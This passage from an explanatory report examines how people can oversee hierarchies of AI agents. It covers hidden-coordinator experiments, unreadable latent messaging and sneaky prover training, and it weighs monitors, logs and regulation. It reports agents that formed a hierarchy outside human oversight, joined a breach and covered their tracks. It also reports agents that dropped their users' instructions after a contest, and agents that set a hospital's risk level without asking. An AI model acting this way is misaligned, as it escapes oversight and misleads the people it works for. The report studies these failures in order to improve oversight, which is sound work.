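The visible leader summarized the discussion at three points under its own name. The hidden coordinator edited and redistributed messages at the same points, and the workers saw only a notice that team policy had changed. In the first task, an automated system made increasingly abusive demands of the group, ending with an order to expel a member into the cold. Each agent could speak to the group or write privately. Fukui measured what he calls dissociation with the index

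D = z(private writing) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average run. This is a measure of word choice and of how much the agents wrote privately, and it shouldn't be taken as evidence of an inner state.

Among groups with long ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 under a hidden leader, −0.08 without a leader and −0.34 under a visible leader. The difference between hidden and visible leaders is large (standardized gap 0.98, p = 0.001), but the difference between a visible leader and no leader could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). So the experiment gives a reason to avoid hidden leaders, but no good evidence that a visible hierarchy is better than a flat group.

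Even the first of these findings is open to question. The hidden coordinator's instructions told it that the others couldn't directly see its statements, which gave it an obvious reason to write privately. Private writing made up about 18% of all actions in these groups, compared with 9% under a visible leader, and the coordinator accounts for roughly half of that difference. The workers under it also wrote privately about twice as often, and the coordinator's instructions don't explain this as easily. But the workers were responding to unexplained policy notices as well as to a hidden coordinator, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

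It is also unclear whether a higher index is worse, because protective words raise it and the paper's title treats a loss of protective behavior as a harm. In the groups with long ethical instructions, agents used an average of 28 protective words under a hidden coordinator, 30 under a visible leader and 31 without a leader. By that simpler measure, the groups without a leader did slightly better than the others.

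In the second task, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group found at least one error, and nearly all found all three, so the task was too easy to show whether structure affected the quality of the work. Fukui scored the reviews by searching for keywords, some of which also appeared in all 60 reviews of an error-free specification. He registered his hypotheses before analyzing any data, but after the first task's runs were complete.

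In this experiment, "visible" means that the workers knew about the leader. A hierarchy could be visible to its workers but hidden from the people responsible for it, or the other way round.

### Who the lead answers to

Agents can have a clear chain of command that no person controls. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work separately formed their own hierarchy outside human oversight and took part in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face.

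Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to serve an orchestrator may make them more willing to drop their own task for one that other agents assign. A worker agent that reliably accepts a manager's corrections might also accept them from an agent that no person put in charge. Anderson also warns that a group doesn't necessarily share its members' properties. For example, each agent might accept correction from people while the group as a whole resists it.

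The peaceful endings in Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages raise the same problem in a milder form. In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The contest was a clear and orderly way to decide, but none of the three users had agreed to it.

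Even the safety lead on the sepsis job made a decision that should have been the hospital's. With Mythos Preview, teams with a lead caught about 19 percentage points more cases than a single agent did. They may have built better programs or just treated more people. A program that treats every patient catches every case, at an average cost of $4,000. A hospital might want that much caution or be unable to afford it, but the agents decided how cautious to be without asking.

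The safety document is a practical place for a person to make that choice, because the manager writes it before the coders begin. A developer could have the team wait until someone at the hospital has read it and decided how many missed cases are acceptable at what cost. The safety lead would then enforce the hospital's decision instead of its own.

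## Can people understand what a hierarchy of agents reports to them?

A hospital can't decide how many missed sepsis cases to accept unless somebody explains the trade-off in terms its staff understand. In a hierarchy of agents, people get most of their information from reports that one agent writes about the work of others, and they rarely have time to check much of it.

### How little a person can read

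In the second Fermat run, a thousand agents wrote about two billion output tokens in 28.7 hours. If a token is three quarters of a word on average, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 34 years to read them all.

- The agents wrote 1.5 billion words (2 billion × 0.75).
- The person reads 120,000 words a day (250 × 60 × 8).
- A day's reading therefore covers 0.008% of the text, or one word in 12,500.

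Reading everything would take 12,500 working days, or about 50 years. This is an underestimate, because much of the text was code, which takes longer to follow than prose. Even with one reader per agent, each reader would need twelve and a half working days to read the text from a run that lasted little more than a day.

So people have to rely on summaries. If each of the 999 helpers sent the lead 100 words, a person would need just under seven hours to read them all. The lead could condense them into a 2,000-word report that takes eight minutes to read, but it would have room for only two words per helper. A flat team would write just as much and could also appoint an agent to summarize it, so a hierarchy's only advantage here is that it already has an agent for the job.

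### What changes on the way up

Suppose the Researcher in the laptop team finds that two of ten reviews describe a charger that melted. The Analyst writes that "some customers report charger problems". The Manager tells the client that customers are satisfied overall, with minor complaints about accessories. Each sentence is a fair summary of most of what the agent read. But the client has no reason to ask about the chargers, because the Analyst left out how serious the fault was and the Manager treated it as minor.

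Warnings and qualifications are especially easy to lose. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues had agents chair a parliamentary inquiry, the agents left out both stated limitations in 47% of their citations and kept at least one in the other 53%. If a second layer of agents dropped limitations at the same rate, only about 28% of citations would reach the top with any limitation attached (0.53 × 0.53). Reminding the agents of their duties would raise that share to about 45%. These omissions are Williamson's control loss in the upward direction, except that the worker's original words are still in the log, so a summary can link to them.

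Yan and colleagues describe a case that shows why such links matter. A developer used their diagnostic tool, InconLens, to find out why a system with a central orchestrator kept failing to rebalance an investment portfolio. According to an AI-written summary of the errors, agents kept searching websites without making progress, while the more successful runs had switched to writing scripts that fetched the data. The summary described the pattern correctly but didn't give the cause, which the developer found in the raw log. After repeated visits, a website had required proof that the visitor was human, and the system could neither provide it nor detect that it was stuck.

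She proposed that the orchestrator detect stalled searches and change its approach sooner. With only the summary, she might have rewritten the search instructions instead. Yan and colleagues also warn that AI-written summaries can contain invented details, which is another reason to let people trace the summaries back to the log.

### What happened when people supervised agents

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* reports one of the few studies of people working with an orchestrated team of agents. In its prototype, a planner turns a question into a chart of subtasks and gives each one to an agent that writes code, calculates, searches the web or answers commonsense questions. People can inspect and edit the chart, run any step separately and read its output.

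The participants were 13 volunteers from an industrial research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily. Each worked on eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They started from a plan that could contain errors, which they had to repair to produce the right answer. In one session, they could edit the chart by hand or ask the planner to redo the whole plan. In the other, they could also ask it to redo a selected part, or to merge or split steps.

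| Average result | Basic tools | With the extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the plan (of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing the chart (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The extra tools made editing feel easier but did not improve the results. The gap in correct answers was four questions out of 52, which could easily be chance. More importantly, the plans contained nearly all the essential steps, yet a third of the final answers were wrong. A person can therefore find every necessary step in a plan and still get a wrong answer.

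The participants also checked less as they got tired. Early in a session, they recalculated figures and opened intermediate results, but later they accepted answers that looked plausible. The researchers observed this but did not count the checks, so the size of the decline is unknown. They also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, but the two ratings aren't comparable because the first is about information from language models in general and the second is about the tools for merging and splitting steps. The participants were experienced users working with small plans and only four kinds of agent, and the whole study took them one to three hours. People who supervise larger teams of agents all day would probably check even less.

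The planner may fail to fix a fault even after a person has found it. In a separate test without participants, the researchers damaged plans for 50 mathematics problems and gave the planner a correct description of each repair. The repaired plan gave the right answer 84% of the time when the planner rewrote the whole plan, but 55% when it saw and rewrote only the part that needed changing. Rewording a faulty step worked well either way, but adding a missing step worked 86% of the time with the whole plan and only 13% with the part. A person who corrects one worker's task should therefore have the orchestrator reconsider the rest of the plan.

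The evaluation of InconLens was smaller. Five experts who hadn't helped design it each attended a session of about 70 minutes, with an introduction, five tasks and an interview. The tasks took them from an overview of several runs down to the raw logs of the portfolio case. They rated the mental demand at 2.8 out of 7, and one said the tool replaced hours of comparing logs line by line. But nobody did the same tasks without the tool, and Yan and colleagues don't report how often the experts found the right cause. The study is good evidence that developers like to move from a summary to the log, but it doesn't show that this improves their diagnoses.

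Both studies used systems with a central orchestrator, so neither can show whether people understand a hierarchy better than a flat team. No published user study seems to have compared the two. Yan and colleagues suggest extending their tool to flat teams by having each agent report its information and intentions in a standard format, but they haven't tested this.

### Agents that decide what people see

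Companies already use agents to ration human attention. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a team with a large backlog of software work. One group of agents sorted the tasks by difficulty, and another wrote code for the easy and medium ones. People first reviewed every decision and marked those that needed human input, then taught the agents to bring them that kind of decision. The agents also learned to batch their questions, repeat the necessary background and limit how many items each person saw at once.

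Some teams at Anthropic have an agent whose only job is to choose which messages reach people. Others limit how much work agents may do in a day, so that people can keep up with the reviews. The company gives no measurements of how well any of this works. The advice to start by reviewing everything seems right, because people can't teach an agent which decisions matter until they have seen a representative set of them.

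When the filter forwards a trivial question, somebody complains and the team adjusts it, but a serious question that it holds back may go unnoticed. A team that corrects only the mistakes it sees will gradually train the filter to forward too little. To prevent this, a person could regularly read a random selection of what the filter held back.

### Messages without words

The agents discussed so far communicate in ordinary language, so people can read their messages whether the team is a hierarchy or flat. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a method in which agents pass on their internal states instead.

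At each step, a language model computes a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers, and uses it to choose the next token. Most of the information in the list is lost when the model picks a single token. In LatentMAS, the agent doesn't pick one. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W and uses the result as its next input:

e = hW, where W ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

W_in converts tokens into the numbers the model takes as input, W_out converts a hidden state into a score for each possible next token, and ⁺ marks an approximate inverse. W therefore converts the model's output format back into its input format.

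The agent repeats this, typically for 40 to 80 steps. It then hands over its key-value cache, the stored results of everything it has processed. The next agent adds this cache to its own and continues as if it had done the earlier work itself. Only the last agent writes text.

Zou and colleagues tested small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) in a chain of four agents and in a simple hierarchy, where specialists in mathematics, science and code each considered the question and a summarizer combined their work. The best-known result is a 14.6% gain in accuracy over a single agent, but the average gain over the same teams communicating in text was 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for the hierarchy. These seem to be relative gains. The published scores for the chain imply an average gain of about 1.5 percentage points.

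*LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller difference between text and LatentMAS in a similar hierarchy on seven benchmarks. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 75.6% using text and 75.9% using LatentMAS. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 79.2% and 79.6%. So these teams lost little or no accuracy by using readable messages.

LatentMAS was about four times as fast as text in both arrangements, and it used 71% fewer output tokens in the chain and 84% fewer in the hierarchy. Time is a fairer measure than tokens, because internal reasoning uses computation without producing tokens. If we measure the legibility tax as extra time, it is about 300%. The gap may grow. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to compress the internal states of three agents into 64 vectors, which made the team about 2.5 times as fast as LatentMAS with similar accuracy.

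Keeping messages readable may sacrifice less performance than these results suggest. The text teams wrote long messages, and a team that wrote shorter ones would save some of the time and stay readable. A single agent reasoning in text was also faster than the LatentMAS chain in 21 of 24 comparisons, although it was always less accurate. LatentMAS suits copies of one model, because the caches have to match layer by layer. A developer who wants a reviewer from a different model family, so that it doesn't share the worker's blind spots, would probably need text or a trained converter.

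### Do the agents use these messages?

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested whether agents that do better when they exchange internal states do so because they are passing on useful information. They replaced the message about the current question with one that the same sender had produced for a different question. The table splits the message's total effect on accuracy, in percentage points, into the part that remained after the swap and the part that depended on the right content.

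| Questions and model size | Total effect | Remained with the wrong message | Due to the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition mathematics, 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| School mathematics, 4 billion | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School mathematics, 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

On competition mathematics, more than half of the benefit came from receiving any message, even one about another problem. On school mathematics, the smaller model's total benefit was near zero because two effects almost cancelled out. The samples had only 40 to 100 questions, and the content effect for the larger model could be zero on both sets. Still, the results show that better scores don't prove that agents understood one another.

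This matters for oversight because a person reading a text message would notice at once if it was about the wrong problem, but it took a controlled experiment to find out whether the content of internal states mattered.

Zou and colleagues offer a debugging mode that converts internal states into text. They also show that these states lie in much the same region of the model's representation space as the words that a team of agents communicating in text would have used. This suggests the states and words have related meanings, but it doesn't show that a particular translation is accurate.

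*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes a compromise in which agents exchange internal states with each other but write final answers and justifications in text. People can still read the part they read most often, but they lose the record they would need to check whether the justification is true. A developer who adopts this compromise should at least keep a readable log of actions and their results.

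### Where the "legibility tax" comes from

The idea of a legibility tax grew out of Jan Leike's 2022 essay on alignment taxes. Kirchner, Leike and others at OpenAI then applied the idea of an alignment tax to readable reasoning in a 2024 paper.

In one study, researchers trained a model to solve grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Nobody had trained the model to be obscure, but its reward didn't depend on clarity. The same could happen to the messages in a team of agents if developers train the team only on its final results.

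To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a much smaller one, called the verifier. The larger model was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as correct, but the solutions had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier was trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the process repeated over several rounds. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as they could judge the model's solutions from before this training, and the model solved more problems than it had before. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, and that gap was the legibility tax.

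Training worked when the verifier was roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth the size of the model writing the solutions, but became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size. When the two models were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the model writing them could easily predict the verifier's mistakes. This suggests that an orchestrator as capable as its workers may not push them to write clearly enough for a person, although Kirchner and colleagues did not test teams.

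They suspected they had overestimated the tax, because they had made one text serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested leaving the working alone and training a second model to explain it. Kim and Lee tried this in 2026 and lost almost no accuracy.

Kim and Lee also dropped the earlier requirement that a checkable solution be correct. Their translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and a good verifier must then reject the result. This is a better standard for reports from agents, because a report on a failed run should make the failure easy to see, and a translator that quietly corrected the answer would hide it.

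### Is a readable report true?

A report can be easy to read and still be wrong about what happened. This may not matter for a mathematical proof, because readers can check each step without knowing how the model found it. But a supervisor who reads "I tested the program and found no errors" needs to know whether the agent ran the test.

The sneaky role shows how training can make misleading text more convincing. Early wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. In a pilot study, people caught fewer of the wrong solutions as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues say the pilot had design flaws. Agents rewarded when a manager approves their reports could learn something similar without being given a sneaky role.

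Kirchner and colleagues warn that training models to make their reasoning look clear could also make them better at hiding their intentions. Leaving the reasoning alone and asking for a separate explanation avoids some of this risk, but then somebody has to check that the explanation matches the reasoning. Kim and Lee checked only whether the final answers matched, and found that they did 99.8% of the time.

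None of these experiments measured how often an agent's report matches its actions. A developer could test part of this by adapting Zhang and Emu's method to text and replacing a worker's report with one from a different task. If the orchestrator still makes the same decision, the original report can't be the reason for that decision, even if the orchestrator cites it.

A simpler protection is to keep activity logs separate from what the agents write. The software that runs the agents can log which files they opened, which tests they ran and what came back. These logs are evidence of what happened, provided that the agents can't edit them. The agents' own plans, explanations and summaries may be wrong. If a worker reports that all tests passed, a program can look for the test run in the log. It is harder for a program to verify that a worker chose a supplier for the reason it gave.

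### What to read and what to check automatically

Automated checks should cover every record that has a definite right answer, such as test results, figures copied from a source, spending limits, permissions and claims about actions in the log. They can also detect repeated actions that make no progress, as in the portfolio case. Software can check all thousand agents without getting tired. In the Fermat runs, Lean checked the proofs, so people didn't need to read them. But someone still had to check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the theorem, because Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement.

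People should read the parts that require judgment. First, they should read the goal and the plan before work starts, because a mistake there affects every worker and is hard to trace later. Next, they should read requests to do something hard to undo. They should also see objections, failed checks and stated limitations in the worker's own words, since these are easy to lose in a summary.

Finally, people should check a random sample of the claims in the reports against the log. If 5% of the claims are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one false claim. If only one claim in a thousand is false, the chance is about 6%. Sampling can therefore show whether the reports are generally reliable, but it will usually miss a rare disaster, so dangerous actions need approval every time.

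All this could fit into a working day. A 2,000-word plan, twenty objections or requests of 300 words each, and sixty claims with 500 words of linked log each come to 38,000 words, or about two and a half hours of reading. But checking takes longer than reading. The experts who traced failures for the Who&When benchmark spent about 27 minutes on each log, and at that rate sixty claims would take 27 hours. Checking one claim is probably much quicker than finding the cause of a failure, but a developer should time a few real checks before deciding how many to ask for. Because people check less carefully as they tire, reviewers should start with the plan and the dangerous actions, and split the sample into short sessions.

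## When is a readable hierarchy worth its cost?

Extra tokens, lost performance and a supervisor's reading time all have a price, and so do the mistakes that good oversight prevents. A developer can therefore keep a hierarchy if the harm it prevents is greater than the value and money it gives up. Per task, that means keeping it when

e × H × g > V × s + c × k

The left side is the harm that the hierarchy prevents:

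- e is the share of tasks in which the agents make a harmful error.
- H is the average harm one of these errors does, in dollars, if nobody catches it.
- g is the gain in detection. It equals the share of harmful errors caught in time with the hierarchy, minus the share caught with the best alternative.

The right side is what the hierarchy gives up:

- V is the value of a completed task, and s is the drop in the success rate.
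- c is the cost of running the alternative on one task, and k is the fraction that the hierarchy adds to it.

An error counts as caught in time only if a person or an agent stops it before it does harm.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 51.5% increase in token use, which Agachan and colleagues measured. A company gives a team of agents 10,000 tasks worth $20 each. A flat team costs $1 per task, makes ten harmful errors that would each do $5,000 of damage if uncaught, and catches 40% of them. A hierarchy's completion rate is two percentage points lower, but it catches 70% of the errors.

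| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | 10,000 × 2% × $20 | $4,000 |
| Extra running cost | 10,000 × 51.5% × $1 | $5,150 |
| Total cost of the hierarchy | $4,000 + $5,150 | $9,150 |
| Harm prevented | 10 × $5,000 × (70% − 40%) | $15,000 |
| Net gain | $15,000 − $9,150 | $5,850 |

The ten errors put $50,000 at risk, so to break even the hierarchy would have to raise detection by at least 18.3 percentage points ($9,150 / $50,000), to 58.3% of harmful errors.

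This calculation leaves out the supervisor's time. The net gain is 58.5 cents per task, which pays for 35 seconds of work at $60 an hour. The gain disappears if the hierarchy's reports take more than 35 seconds longer to check than the flat team's, and grows if they are quicker to check. If each false alarm takes a person five minutes to clear, 1,170 extra false alarms, equal to 12% of the tasks, would also use up the whole gain.

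### When the answer changes

The next table shows how many more percentage points of errors the hierarchy must catch than the flat team to break even, depending on how common and how damaging the errors are. The flat team already catches 40% of errors, so a hierarchy can add at most 60 points.

| Harmful errors in 10,000 tasks | $1,000 each | $5,000 each | $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | impossible | impossible | 22.9 |
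| 10 | impossible | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 18.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

For a given gain in detection, whether the hierarchy pays for itself depends only on the total amount at risk. With a 30-point gain, it pays for itself once that total exceeds $30,500. Below $15,250, it can't pay for itself even if it catches everything.

The answer also depends on the type of task. On Kim and colleagues' planning tasks, the hierarchy scored five points below the flat team. A gap that size would raise the cost in the example to $15,150, just above the $15,000 of harm prevented. On financial analysis, the hierarchy scored two points higher, which would cut its cost to $1,150 and the break-even gain to 2.3 points. Where a hierarchy both scores higher and costs less, as OrgAgent's did on most of its tests, a developer can choose it without estimating harm.

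The flat team can be the better choice when tasks are valuable. If each task were worth $200 and nothing else changed, the lost work alone would come to $40,000. But errors on valuable tasks often do more damage, so a developer should estimate task value and error damage together.

A hierarchy can also pass this test and still be the wrong choice if there is a cheaper way to catch the same errors. In the coding experiments by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, a critic that ran its own tests added at most 25% to the cost. If the company added a critic like that to its flat team for $2,500 and detection rose from 40% to 60% (the 60% is also invented), it would prevent $10,000 of harm, for a net gain of $7,500. The hierarchy would then cost $6,650 more than the flat team with a critic and prevent only another $5,000 of harm. This is why the formula compares a hierarchy with the best alternative, which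 may not be a flat team alone.

### Where the calculation fails

The biggest problem is that nobody has measured the detection rates, though the error counts from Kim and colleagues allow a rough guess. Their orchestrator-worker team made about a fifth fewer contradictions than the flat team and a quarter fewer omissions, with no difference in numerical errors. If both teams started with the same number of mistakes and the flat team caught 40% of them, the hierarchy would have caught between 40% and 56%, a gain of 0 to 16 percentage points. That is less than the gain required in the example. However, most of those mistakes were probably harmless, and the counts leave out anything a person reading the record would have noticed.

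A company could measure its own detection rates by planting errors. It would need about 40 planted errors per team to have an 80% chance of telling a 70% detection rate from a 40% one, and about 260 per team to show that the gain is larger than the break-even figure of 18.3 points. Only one task in a thousand contains a real error, so waiting for 260 real errors would take about 260,000 tasks per team.

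Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $5 million has the same expected cost as ten certain losses of $5,000, but a company with $2 million in the bank could survive the ten small losses and not the large one. A hospital may refuse to put any price on a death, in which case it can't calculate an expected cost.

Requiring a person's approval for actions like these makes more sense than reorganizing the whole team. If 20 of the 10,000 tasks involve something hard to undo and each approval takes 15 minutes, the approvals cost $300 at the same hourly rate. The agents have to get approval before they change anything. Xiong and colleagues point out that current protocols for connecting agents have no built-in way to clean up a partly updated database when a job stops halfway.

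The formula also doesn't show what happens when many agents make the same mistake at once. If the orchestrator has a 70% chance of catching each of ten errors independently, the probability that all ten get through is about six in a million. If the errors come from one weakness that the orchestrator either recognizes or doesn't, there is a 30% chance that all ten get through and the company loses the full $50,000. The orchestrator catches seven errors on average in both cases.

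One advantage of repeated mistakes is that finding one can reveal the others, but somebody has to compare results across teams. An orchestrator that sees only its own team's job can't tell that a hundred other orchestrators have just approved the same error.

### Using a hierarchy by default

Some researchers would use a hierarchy unless there is a good reason not to. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, come close to this view. They argue that hierarchical supervision best fits the way companies already manage software, because it makes clear where responsibility lies and keeps oversight manageable. It also makes a failed step easier to retry or reverse. They consider peer collaboration harder to audit because it is harder to trace where a result came from.

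The uncertainty about harm gives this view some support. In the example, wrongly choosing the hierarchy costs a company at most $9,150, while wrongly choosing the flat team leaves it $50,850 worse off if the ten errors cost $20,000 each. A default also protects against wishful thinking, since a project manager with a deadline has an incentive to assume that errors will be rare and cheap. Reviewers who always see the same kind of record may also get better at reading it.

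But all of this assumes that the hierarchy catches more errors. If it doesn't, the company pays $9,150 for nothing every time. Xiong and colleagues base their preference on how such systems work and did not run experiments. They also describe a case in which a hierarchy provides very little accountability. An orchestrator asks another agent to assess a financial risk and receives the answer "Low Risk". The protocol gives the orchestrator no way to demand proof of which data the agent analyzed, so nobody can check the work even though everyone knows who delegated it.

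### Choosing the structure for each task

Lattimer and colleagues found that the best way to group agents depended on the task, which is a reason not to set a single default. A developer who changes the structure from task to task needs safeguards that work with every structure, such as logs, limited permissions and monitoring.

In the thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, the team had a lead, but its main safeguards did not depend on one. According to Martin and the other Anthropic researchers who ran it, the agents worked on isolated machines with no internet access. A classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) checked every command and file edit before it took effect. Requests to the shared code repository and database had to pass through a gateway outside the agents' machines, and a grader checked each proof the agents submitted. A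 separate monitor reviewed every action offline.

The researchers could have kept all of these controls while replacing the lead and its 999 helpers with a thousand peers. Keeping the lead but dropping the controls would have been much riskier.

The run was an easy case, however, and the researchers call it a toy experiment. Proving a theorem doesn't require the internet, and Lean can check the result. A team that emails customers or pays suppliers can't work in isolation. A classifier that checks one action at a time might also approve a series of steps that each look harmless but together cause harm. The offline monitor could find such a pattern, but only after the agents had acted.

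Even so, where the controls are available, the argument for this approach seems stronger, because they act on what agents do and so still work when the lead is mistaken. Xiong and colleagues prefer hierarchy, but they also want stronger isolation, limited credentials and delegation that can be revoked.

### Keeping a flat team and assigning safety duties

A developer can also leave the team flat and make particular agents responsible for particular risks. Freeman recommended a similar approach for political groups, and *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* proposes one for agents.

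Adding a safety lead to a flat team could be cheap. If it raised the running cost of the flat team in the example by 20%, or $2,000, without lowering the team's success rate, it would pay for itself by raising detection by four points. Srinivasan and colleagues found that safety leads had much larger effects than that on their sepsis job, but they measured the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught, not the share of errors the agents caught.

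Those teams had a manager. A safety lead might do worse in a team of peers, because nobody would have to tell it when the plan changed. A single lead also couldn't follow the work of a thousand agents. If the lead is responsible only for safety, the record may still not show who made an ordinary decision, such as dropping a product from a report. This arrangement therefore looks most promising for small teams whose main risks are known in advance.

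### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Some developers don't want to trade control for performance at all. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the code's one overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the code. It asked for public comments and plans to publish a revised version around the end of the year, which will guide its models from 2027.

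BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes three of the code's requirements. A model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must count any violation of the code as a failure. The last requirement puts human control above finishing a task, so an agent that gets around a restriction to complete a job has failed even if the result is good.

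A developer following Microsoft's code would first discard every arrangement in which the agents resist correction, and only then compare the drawbacks of the rest. The formula requires a guess at the value of control, which this limit avoids. But the limit works only if somebody can tell whether an agent has broken it, so it needs detection as much as the formula does.

The code is about how models behave, and these requirements don't favor a hierarchy over a flat team, because agents in either can accept correction from a person. The requirement to communicate understandably could matter more. If it applies to messages between agents, it would rule out methods like LatentMAS, in which agents exchange internal states instead of words, even though such methods are several times as fast as exchanging text.

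Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, linked the code to the July attack on Hugging Face, which he called "a warning shot". According to BNN Bloomberg, about 700 OpenAI agents carried out the attack and sometimes tried to cover their tracks. Agents that hide their actions can also mislead an orchestrator, and an orchestrator could help them. This is another reason to keep logs where the agents can't edit them.

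### Will competition push developers to drop the structure?

Microsoft AI had said that it wanted AI to work within limits rather than with a high degree of autonomy. Paul Roetzer, who founded the Marketing AI Institute, agrees with that aim but doubts that Microsoft can stick to it, because the company has to justify its investment to shareholders and may come under immense pressure to give up its position if its rivals keep racing ahead. He was talking about Microsoft's overall strategy, but the same argument applies to any safeguard that costs money.

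In the example, the pressure could come from a rival that has no hierarchy. The hierarchy adds 51.5 cents to the cost of a $20 task, so the rival could charge about 2.6% less and also complete more tasks. Customers would notice both right away, but they would rarely notice an error that somebody had prevented.

The company may not bear all of the harm either. The hierarchy prevents $15,000 of harm at a cost of $9,150, so it makes financial sense for the company only if at least 61% of that harm would fall on the company. If half would fall on customers or the public, the company saves money by dropping the hierarchy, but the company, its customers and the public together are $5,850 worse off. The company has this incentive even without competitors, but competition makes it harder to keep paying for the hierarchy at a loss.

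So far, competition hasn't eliminated hierarchies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell systems in which a lead agent directs others, and Xiong and colleagues describe hierarchical supervision as common in current systems. Developers have reasons to use a lead agent other than oversight, such as dividing up a large job. But a company could keep its hierarchy and drop the features that help people oversee it, such as pauses for approval, time to read reports, and messages clear enough for an outsider. Competition is more likely to remove these features than the hierarchy itself.

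Companies will probably keep a safeguard longer if it adds little expense or delay. Storing a log costs little and doesn't slow the agents down, so a company gains hardly anything by giving it up. It gains more by no longer waiting for a person, which may delay the agents by hours.

Companies could also agree to accept the same drawbacks, so that none loses business by being careful. Suleyman called for the leading AI companies to coordinate, and BNN Bloomberg notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for the industry to pace its development days earlier. But a voluntary agreement is fragile because each company gains by breaking it while the others comply, and companies can abandon it more easily than a law.

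### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and a company can't avoid them by showing that they cost more than they save. High-risk systems include stand-alone AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery can also count. A team of agents that screens job applicants would normally be covered, while one that writes market reports about laptops probably wouldn't.

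Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how the system works. For the team that screens applicants, useful records would include which agent read each application, what information it passed on and which agent recommended a rejection. The article doesn't go into this much detail about teams of agents.

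Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. How much oversight is required depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

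Neither duty applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that. The National Law Review reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles. The new dates, as given in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), are:

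| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Neither article requires a hierarchy. A flat team could comply if it kept adequate logs and a trained person could understand its output, override it and stop it. A hierarchy would need the same things. An orchestrator that checks its workers doesn't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires oversight by people. But a hierarchy might make compliance easier, for example if a person can stop the whole team by stopping its orchestrator.

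A developer of a high-risk system should therefore rule out any arrangement that can't meet these duties and apply the formula to the rest. Compliance costs affect the comparison only if they differ between the remaining arrangements. If a flat team needs $3,000 of extra logging and training to comply and a hierarchy needs $1,000, the hierarchy's net cost in the example falls from $9,150 to $7,150, and the break-even gain in detection falls from 18.3 points to 14.3.

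The postponement also gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work. Data Protection Report explains that the standards will set out how providers can comply, and that a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The standards could favor certain kinds of log or stop control, which would make some team structures easier to approve than others.
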